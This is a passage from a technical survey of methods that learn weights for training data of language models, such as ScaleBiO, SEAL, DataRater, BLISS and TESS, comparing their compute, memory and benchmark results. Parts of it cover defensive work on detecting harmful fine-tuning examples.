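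A second set of experiments, on general instructions, used 18 data sources. Nine were translations of Alpaca into other languages, which Pan and colleagues included as irrelevant data. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers out of 10. ScaleBiO scored highest on all three models. On Llama-3-8B, it scored 7.12, compared with 6.89 for RHO-LOSS and 6.11 for equal weights.

The learned weights are harder to explain. On Gemma-2-9B, the three sources with the highest weights were Portuguese, Korean and Italian translations, which together received 46% of the total. Yet the model scored better than with any other method. On Qwen-2-7B, one source received 94.5%. Such extreme shares are expected when weights compete for a fixed total, so they may be a poor guide to which data are good. Weights learned on Llama-3-8B slightly raised the score of the larger Llama-3-70B, from 7.85 to 8.05, but the weights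 varied widely between model families.

The experiments took about 6,000 processor-hours in total, or a month on the eight-processor machine.

### Dropping the second model

Training two language models at once takes a lot of compute, so *SEAL* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data that keep a language model safe, removes the second one. This changes the result, because text is never perfectly predictable and the second model's loss therefore depends on the weights. If a model could fit any training set perfectly, the lowest possible weighted loss would be zero for all weights, and removing the second model would change nothing.

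Without that model, the objective is $G(\theta)+\lambda L_w(\theta)$, and the derivative with respect to $w_i$ is $\lambda f_i(\theta)$. With a fixed total weight, the examples with the lowest losses gain weight. Suppose one answer has a loss of 0.5 under both models, and another has a loss of 2.6 under the second model and 2.0 under the one that also saw clean data. ScaleBiO's rule favours the second answer because clean data lowered its loss, while the simplified rule favours the first because it is easy to predict. An answer consisting only of a full stop is even easier to predict, so the simplified rule could give more weight to the malformed examples that ScaleBiO filtered out, though no published test seems to have checked this.

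Du and colleagues compared the two methods in their study of data selection for language models. They chose training data for Llama-2-7B from about 200,000 instructions, giving each example its own weight. By their count, updating the weights by a one-step lookahead with central differences takes three backward passes, ScaleBiO takes two, and SEAL takes one.

| Method | Training time | Average score, mathematics and programming |
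|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | 21.5% |
| SEAL | 39.6 hours | 20.7% |
| ScaleBiO | 59.8 hours | 21.7% |

SEAL took a third less time and scored a point lower. Neither method did clearly better than random selection. Du and colleagues were testing their own competing method, TESS, but the result still suggests that ScaleBiO's success with a few large sources does not carry over easily to single examples. An example's weight can be learned only from the few times that example appears in training, whereas a source's weight is learned from thousands of losses at every stage.

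ScaleBiO also needed 188 gigabytes of memory. TESS trains its two models one after the other and needed 157.

In a second test, Du and colleagues used the weights to find harmful examples in ordinary instruction data. They fine-tuned models on the lowest-weighted examples and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, so a higher rate means better detection. The compliance rate averaged 37.4% with ScaleBiO's weights and 35.3% with SEAL's, compared with 29.3% for random examples. The order varied by model, and SEAL was six points ahead on Llama-3.1-8B.

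### Exact gradients through long runs

In other recent work, Kemaev and colleagues reduce the memory needed for unrolling without approximating the derivatives. They change how software computes Hessian-vector products. By default, the software differentiates backwards through a backward pass, which requires storing the intermediate results of both. Their method, MixFlow-MG, uses forward differentiation for the outer calculation, which computes the derivative as the program runs and so doesn't need to store the results of the inner backward pass. Both methods give the same answer because the Hessian is symmetric.

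The change takes a few lines of code. In a representative test, it cut the memory used for temporary results by up to 95% and running time by up to 25%. Memory use still grows with the number of steps, and large runs still need a lot of hardware. For example, DataRater, a learned data filter from 2025, used 64 of Google's TPU processors to unroll eight steps.

Engstrom and colleagues differentiate through entire training runs. A program with fixed random choices always repeats the same run, so their algorithm, REPLAY, can recompute a state instead of storing it. REPLAY splits the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then splits the last segment into $k$ parts in the same way, and keeps splitting the last part until it is short enough to hold in memory. REPLAY works backwards through that part, deletes its states, and moves to the part before it.

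A run of $T$ steps requires about $k\log_k T$ stored states and as much training as $1+\log_k T$ ordinary runs. With 1,000 steps and $k=10$, this means storing 30 states instead of 1,000 and doing about four times as much training. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, storage would fall from 84 terabytes to 2.5.

Even an exact gradient can be useless. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values in standard training setups, because a tiny change to the data early in training can have large and erratic effects on the final model. They looked for setups in which the final model changes smoothly with the data. To test a setup, they trained the model three times, on the original data, on slightly changed data and on data with twice the change, and checked whether the parameters kept moving in the same direction. For a small image classifier, it helped to widen the layers, scale down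 the output and put the normalisation before each non-linear function, though accuracy fell slightly.

The data selection method starts with a random set of examples and computes how slightly increasing each example's weight at one training step would change the final loss on target examples. It then adds a copy of some helpful examples, removes a copy of some harmful ones, and trains the model again. On DataComp-small, a competition in choosing captioned images for training, its gain over the previous best method was about as large as that method's gain over using all the data.

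The gains were smaller for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. Compared with training on all the data, selection raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge. LESS reached 35.2% and 41.8%. The selection also showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because it adjusted 270,679 counts to fit a handful of target examples. Computing the gradient through the full training run removes short-horizon bias, but a small clean set limits this method as much as any other.

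### The methods compared

"Largest model" in the table refers to the experiments described in this report.

| Method | Extra computation | Memory | Largest model | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookahead | About two ordinary steps per weight update | Keeps results of a backward pass | 28-layer image network | Ignores all later steps |
| Unrolling | A Hessian-vector product for each further step | Grows with the number of steps | BERT-base, 110 million | Ignores steps beyond the last one unrolled |
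| Implicit differentiation | Several Hessian-vector products per weight update | Independent of the number of steps | BERT-base, 110 million | Assumes training has converged |
| Central differences (PACMR-DPO) | Two gradients and two forward passes per weight update | Close to ordinary LoRA training | Llama-2-7B | One step, with a finite perturbation |
| SAMA | Three backward passes per weight update | About 1.4 times ordinary training | BERT-base, 110 million | Ignores curvature |
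| ScaleBiO | A second model, so two backward passes per step | Two models | Qwen-2.5-32B | Finite penalty, unfinished models |
| SEAL | One backward pass per step, plus clean data | One model | Llama-3-8B | Drops the comparison with a second model |
| REPLAY | About $\log_k T$ additional training runs | About $k\log_k T$ stored states | Gemma-2B with LoRA | None, but needs a smooth training setup |

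## Scoring examples the weighting network has not seen

ScaleBiO took 60 hours to weight about 200,000 instructions for Llama-2-7B. A corpus for training a language model from scratch can hold billions of documents, and learning a separate weight for each would take far too much computation. A network trained on a small sample could score the rest with little computation, provided its scores are accurate for those examples too.

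Whether new examples get a useful weight depends on what the weights belong to:

| Weights belong to | Used in | New example, known source | New example, new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples | SEAL | No weight | No weight |
| Whole sources | ScaleBiO, DORM as tested | The source's weight, however good or bad the example | No weight |
| A weighting network | Meta-Weight-Net | Its own weight | Its own weight, which may be wrong |

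Weights for single examples can at least carry over to another model. *SEAL* tests this on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. It uses weights learned with Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, to select 80% of the data for fine-tuning the larger Merlinite-7B. This raised the safety score by 19.1 points over training on everything, compared with 5.0 points for a random 80%. With only 20% of the data, the gain was 14.2 points for the weighted selection and 15.2 for a random one, probably because a short fine-tuning run does little harm to a model that starts out safe. Learning the weights took 20 hours, compared with 16 for fine-tuning on all the data, and would have to be repeated for a new dataset.

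### How DataRater learns to score text

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, trains a network with 50 million parameters that reads a document and outputs a score. Meta-Weight-Net needs the main model's loss on an example, but DataRater uses only the text. One round of its training goes as follows:

1. For each of eight language models with 400 million parameters, draw a batch of 128 documents and score them.
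2. Turn the scores $s_i$ into weights that add up to one: $w_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$.
3. Update each language model on its weighted batch, then repeat with a second batch.
4. Compute each model's loss on held-out documents, and differentiate it through both updates with respect to DataRater's parameters.
5. Pass each of the eight gradients through its own Adam optimiser, and move DataRater by the average of the results.

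The program periodically restarts the language models from random parameters, so DataRater learns from models at different stages of training. Looking more than two updates ahead brought almost no benefit. The size of the language models mattered more, and 400-million-parameter models produced a better filter than 150-million-parameter models.

The weights in step 2 must add up to a fixed total, so a few examples can take most of the weight. Calian and colleagues compared DataRater at four stages of its training and chose the version after 8,000 updates. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the method depends on stopping training at the right time.

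Once trained, DataRater filters documents instead of weighting them. To discard 75% of the data, it scores 1,024 documents and fills a batch with the 256 highest-scoring ones.

### Results on three corpora

Calian and colleagues trained a separate DataRater for each of three corpora: the Pile, a varied and lightly filtered collection; C4/noclean, a collection of web pages; and C4, a version of those pages cleaned with hand-written rules. They then trained new language models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, and found that filtering improved 73 of 84 results.

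The table shows the 1-billion-parameter models. Accuracy is the average over five tests of common sense and basic science, calculated from the published scores.

| Corpus | Share discarded | Held-out loss, unfiltered | Held-out loss, filtered | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08 | 2.03 | 45.6% | 47.7% |
| C4/noclean | 50% | 1.64 | 1.59 | 41.9% | 42.4% |
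| C4 | 10% | 2.64 | 2.63 | 48.1% | 48.9% |

The hand-written rules that turn C4/noclean into C4 raised accuracy by about six points, from 41.9% to 48.1%, while DataRater raised it by half a point on the same uncleaned pages. However, DataRater's objective was a low loss on more pages of the same kind, which it achieved.

Filtering also saves computation. In the best case, a 1-billion-parameter model matched its unfiltered counterpart with 46.6% less compute, including the compute used for scoring. Training DataRater took about 58.4% of the compute of one such model, so even in the best case, filtering reduces total compute only if at least two models of this size are trained. Training a single larger model could save more compute than DataRater used if the savings persist at that scale, but Calian and colleagues report no filtered models above 1 billion parameters.

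Calian and colleagues chose the shares of data to discard using 50-million-parameter models, and the same shares worked best at every model size. However, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share to keep grows with compute $C$, in proportion to $C^{0.14}$ on one corpus and $C^{0.25}$ on another. Compute rose almost 400-fold between DataRater's smallest and largest models. Even at the slower rate, the best share of the Pile to keep should have risen from 25% to nearly 60%, a change large enough to detect with the five shares that Calian and colleagues tried.

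*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after accounting for noise in the results, and attributed the disagreement to extrapolation. Repetition is a separate reason to filter less in long runs. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a study of captioned images, keeping only the top 10% worked well in short runs but poorly in long ones, because the model saw the same images too many times.

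### What DataRater counts as noise

Many of the lowest-scored documents in the Pile are malformed, with wrongly decoded characters, errors from scanned pages, long stretches of blank space or unprintable symbols. DataRater also gave low scores to tables of numbers, private encryption keys, text in capital letters and text in languages other than English. Most of the Pile's sources contain some documents with very low scores, and assigning one weight to each source could not have removed just those documents.

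In a controlled test, Calian and colleagues replaced varying shares of a document's words with random ones, and the document's weight fell as the share rose. Lightly damaged text can still be worth keeping. For an idealised case, they suggest a weight inversely proportional to the random error that the damage adds to the document's gradient.

DataRater can find damaged text even though its guiding data are held out from the training corpus and have the same faults in the same proportions. Random damage is unpredictable, so training on one garbled page hardly helps a model predict the garbled pages in the held-out data, and such pages are worth little for training.

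Systematic faults are harder to detect. If thousands of pages repeat the same advertisement or false claim, training on some of them lowers the loss on the others, so DataRater's training favors high scores for them. This may be why DataRater gained so little on C4/noclean. One of C4's cleaning rules removes lines without closing punctuation, which menus and other standard page elements tend to lack. C4/noclean keeps these lines, so a model can lower its held-out loss by learning to predict them.

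DataRater can also give good text a low score because it is rare. More than 97% of the Pile is in English, so training on a well-written page in Portuguese does little to lower the held-out loss. Calian and colleagues warn that if the held-out data underrepresent a group of people, DataRater may learn to devalue text relevant to that group.

Different guiding data produce different scores. When Calian and colleagues used conversations selected by people as guiding data, DataRater gave higher scores to forum posts and podcasts. *SkillRater* (Sahi, Dohmann and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a 2-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input. The table gives average accuracy on tests of visual understanding, reading text in images, and science. Each of the three raters or groups of raters had 150 million parameters in total.

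| Filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| DataRater | 45.9% |
| One rater, guided by all three skills | 47.0% |
| Three raters, one per skill | 48.4% |

The three raters in *SkillRater* gave almost uncorrelated scores, so a document that helps with one skill may not help with another, and a single score has to compromise between skills. However, the published update for these raters treats the trained model as a constant. In DataRater, the weights affect the held-out loss only through that model, so the raters in *SkillRater* may have learned from a different signal than DataRater does.

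### Learning from a small sample

Training DataRater takes a lot of compute, partly because it uses eight fairly large models. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with one small model that imitates the language model to be trained. It divides C4 into five parts and uses the first for a warm-up on random data. For each of the other four, a scoring network learns from 0.1% of the documents and then scores all of them, and BLISS keeps the top 20%. The guiding data come from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage.

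Learning the scores took about 1.5% of the compute for training a 1-billion-parameter model. Applying them to the corpus took about 9%, so most of the scoring compute now goes to reading the documents. Average accuracy on nine tests was 47.9%, compared with 46.4% for random selection and 47.5% for MATES, an earlier method that judges documents by a single training step. With standard errors of about 1.4 points, these differences could be due to chance. The lead over MATES was larger, 49.0% to 47.6%, when Hao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same selected data.

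A weighting network can also be reused with a larger model and on data that another method has already filtered. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, trained one alongside a 370-million-parameter model on randomly chosen text, then used it unchanged with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. This added about 9% to the compute. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 48.7% when the larger model trained on random text and from 50.3% to 51.0% when it trained on text selected by a quality rater, but stayed at 48.7% with text selected for its resemblance to Wikipedia and books. Training on twice as much random text raised accuracy more, to 51.4%.

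Yu and colleagues also compared sources of guiding data for the smaller model. Held-out text from the training corpus raised accuracy from 44.0% to 44.6%, and LAMBADA raised it to 45.0%. The held-out text therefore gave more than half the gain that LAMBADA did, though the differences are small.

### Why most weights shrink to zero

TESS, short for Transferable Example Scoring and Selection, is meant to work across datasets. Du and colleagues began by training a network with ScaleBiO's two-model objective. Let $\Delta_i$ be the *loss gap*, the amount by which example $i$'s loss is lower under the model that also saw clean data. If a network $s_\phi$ supplies the weights, it learns to maximise the weighted average gap:

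$$\frac{\sum_i s_\phi(x_i)\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i s_\phi(x_i)}.$$

As in the concentration theorem, this objective pushes the weight of every example towards zero, except the one with the largest gap. Because a network can't easily give a high weight to only one example, lowering most of its outputs eventually lowers the highest ones too. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the weights all approached zero, while the largest weight rose and then fell.

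When nearly all weights are close to zero, the network can no longer distinguish moderately useful examples from harmful ones. More training then makes the selection worse, even on the network's own training data.

### Predicting the loss gap

TESS keeps the loss gap but has the network predict it directly:

1. Train one language model on the training data with equal weights.
2. Train another on the clean data and the training data together.
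3. Compute the loss gap $\Delta_i$ of every training example.
4. Train the network to minimise the average of $(s_\phi(x_i)-\Delta_i)^2$.
5. Use the network to score new examples.

An example with a gap of 0.5 now has a target of 0.5, however large the other gaps are. But the network's sigmoid output is always positive, while the gap is negative for examples that clean data make harder to predict. Unless the program rescales the gaps first, the network cannot match the negative gaps and can only move its output towards zero.

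TESS's weighting network takes ten numbers as input for each example. Eight are distances to the clean examples, four measured between the model's internal representations and four between gradients. The other two are the example's loss and the length of its gradient. TESS therefore needs a forward and a backward pass through a language model for every example it scores, whereas DataRater needs only its own small network.

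To test the scores, Du and colleagues mixed 2,575 mathematics problems with 1,125 harmful prompts that had harmful answers. The clean set was 100 harmful prompts with refusals. They measured the share of unsafe examples among the 1,125 with the lowest scores, which would be about 30% if the scores were random. With ScaleBiO's objective, the share rose and then fell to around 60%. With TESS it reached 98.58%, and 97.96% on a second mixture that the network had not seen. School mathematics and harmful requests are easy to tell apart, so this mainly shows that TESS avoids the collapse.

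### Easy features and shortcuts

A weighting network can also fail on new data because it relies on a feature that predicts the loss gap in only one dataset. Du and colleagues argue that ScaleBiO's objective makes this more likely. They analyse a linear network with two standardised features, an easy one whose covariance with the gap is $c_e$ and a hard one with a smaller covariance $c_h$. ScaleBiO's objective keeps updating the two features' coefficients in the ratio $c_e:c_h$, however much the network has already learned. With squared error, the updates shrink as the predictions improve, and so does the difference between the two features' updates.

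The theorem explains less than this suggests, because if the two features are uncorrelated, both objectives increase the network's coefficients in the same ratio $c_e:c_h$ at every step. Squared error stops the growth, but in this simple case it doesn't shift the network's reliance towards the hard feature.

The experiment is more convincing. Du and colleagues added three artificial features that helped separate safe from unsafe examples in the training data but were misleading in the new data. The table shows the share of unsafe examples found late in training.

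| Method | Strong shortcut, seen data | Strong shortcut, new data | Weak shortcut, seen data | Weak shortcut, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleBiO with a network | 76.0% | 32.4% | 75.6% | 55.6% |
| TESS with ScaleBiO's objective | 84.7% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| TESS | 99.6% | 85.0% | 98.8% | 93.6% |

With the strong shortcut, ScaleBiO found 78.8% of the unsafe examples in the new data early in training, then fell almost to chance. TESS improved from 79.4% to 85.0%. The shortcut still hurt TESS, which had found 98% without it.

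### Finding harmful examples in another dataset

Du and colleagues also tested TESS on the search for harmful examples described earlier. They used two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 lowest-scored examples. A higher compliance rate means better detection. In the transfer test, the network trained on one dataset and scored the other. The table shows averages over models, datasets and three safety benchmarks.

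| Method | Trained on the same data | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 29.3% | – |
| Bi-Anchoring | 42.6% | – |
| ScaleBiO, individual weights | 37.4% | not possible |
| ScaleBiO, network | 32.7% | 23.9% |
| SEAL, network | 33.8% | 25.8% |
| TESS | 53.6% | 48.5% |

On the other dataset, both networks with the older objectives did worse than random selection, while TESS lost only about five points. TESS was not always best, even on the data it trained on. Bi-Anchoring, a fixed rule that ranks examples by their distance from guiding examples, did better than TESS on all three benchmarks for Llama-3-8B on Alpaca (35.0% to 20.5% on HarmBench, for instance), and narrowly better on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca.

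For these safety tests, the network had an eleventh input, designed by hand, that marked examples containing numbers or words such as "list" and "calculate". Du and colleagues added it because earlier research had found that harmless lists and mathematics can weaken a model's safety training. They report no test without this input, so we cannot tell how much of the transfer depends on it.

Most of the benefit on Qwen came from the network and its squared-error objective. Ranking examples by their raw loss gaps gave a compliance rate of 41.0%, compared with 59.2% for TESS. A single example's gap is noisy, and the network smooths it by learning what examples with large gaps have in common.

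A smaller model can also supply the gaps. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 0.5-billion-parameter one made training about six times as fast. Du and colleagues report that the smaller model retained 78% of the larger model's compliance rate on the same data and 84% on the other dataset. But random selection gives a compliance rate of 28.4%, and the smaller model kept only about 57% and 65% of the larger model's gain over random selection.

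### Choosing instructions for mathematics and programming

The second application was choosing training data for Llama-2-7B from a pool of 197,000 instructions. TESS trained on a random 50,000 of them and then scored the whole pool. SEAL and ScaleBiO learn a separate weight for each training example, so they could select only from the 50,000 they trained on. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K mathematics and Codex programming problems, averaged over three amounts of selected data. RDS+, like LESS, ranks examples by a fixed measure of their relevance to the target task.

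| Method | GSM8K | Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 15.15 | 27.93 | 21.54 |
| SEAL, individual weights | 16.35 | 25.00 | 20.67 |
| ScaleBiO, individual weights | 17.13 | 26.35 | 21.74 |
| SEAL, network | 18.93 | 25.90 | 22.41 |
| ScaleBiO, network | 18.37 | 26.58 | 22.47 |
| LESS | 21.25 | 26.57 | 23.91 |
| RDS+ | 20.87 | 28.15 | 24.51 |
| TESS | 23.87 | 29.05 | 26.46 |

TESS had the highest average on both tasks and lost only one of the six comparisons, to RDS+ on Codex with 20,000 examples. The Codex results are weak evidence because the test has only 148 problems. RDS+ won that comparison by one problem, and TESS's average lead over random selection is fewer than two problems. The mathematics results are stronger evidence because they come from 1,319 problems.

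SEAL's individual weights did worse than random selection only because of Codex. The smaller pool does not explain the result, since a random choice from a random 50,000 should be as good as a random choice from the whole pool. In the tests reported in *SEAL*, the method beat random selection by about 8.5 points on Llama-3-8B, but it only had to discard a fifth of the data and had 112,000 safe examples as a guide. When all the training data were harmless, its lead shrank to less than one point.

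TESS took 13.4 hours to train, about a third of SEAL's time on the full pool and less than a quarter of ScaleBiO's. Nearly all of this saving comes from training on a quarter of the data. Per training example, TESS took about 1.0 second, ScaleBiO 1.1 and SEAL 0.7. TESS also needed about a sixth less memory than ScaleBiO.

Before TESS, BLISS had scored unseen documents from the corpus it was trained on, and Yu and colleagues had applied a weighting network to text selected differently from its training data. Du and colleagues nonetheless describe TESS as the first method of its kind to generalise to unseen data. TESS adds transfer between separately collected datasets, though only between Alpaca and Dolly, two English instruction datasets.

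### Would the scores transfer to preference pairs?

None of these papers tested a weighting network on flipped preference pairs from a dataset it had not seen. Detecting malformed examples in new datasets is more promising, because the damage is visible in the text and looks much the same across datasets. Both responses in a flipped pair are intact, so a network that reads only the text would have to judge which one is better, as a reward model does.

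Some of TESS's inputs could help identify flipped preference pairs. If the DPO loss replaces the usual one, a flipped pair should have a higher loss under the model trained on clean pairs, and reversing the label also reverses the direction of the gradient. But the network could also learn shortcuts based on features such as response length. If the longer response is usually better in the first dataset, the network may learn to give a low weight to any pair whose label favours the shorter one. It would then give low weights to correct labels in a second dataset with many concise answers.
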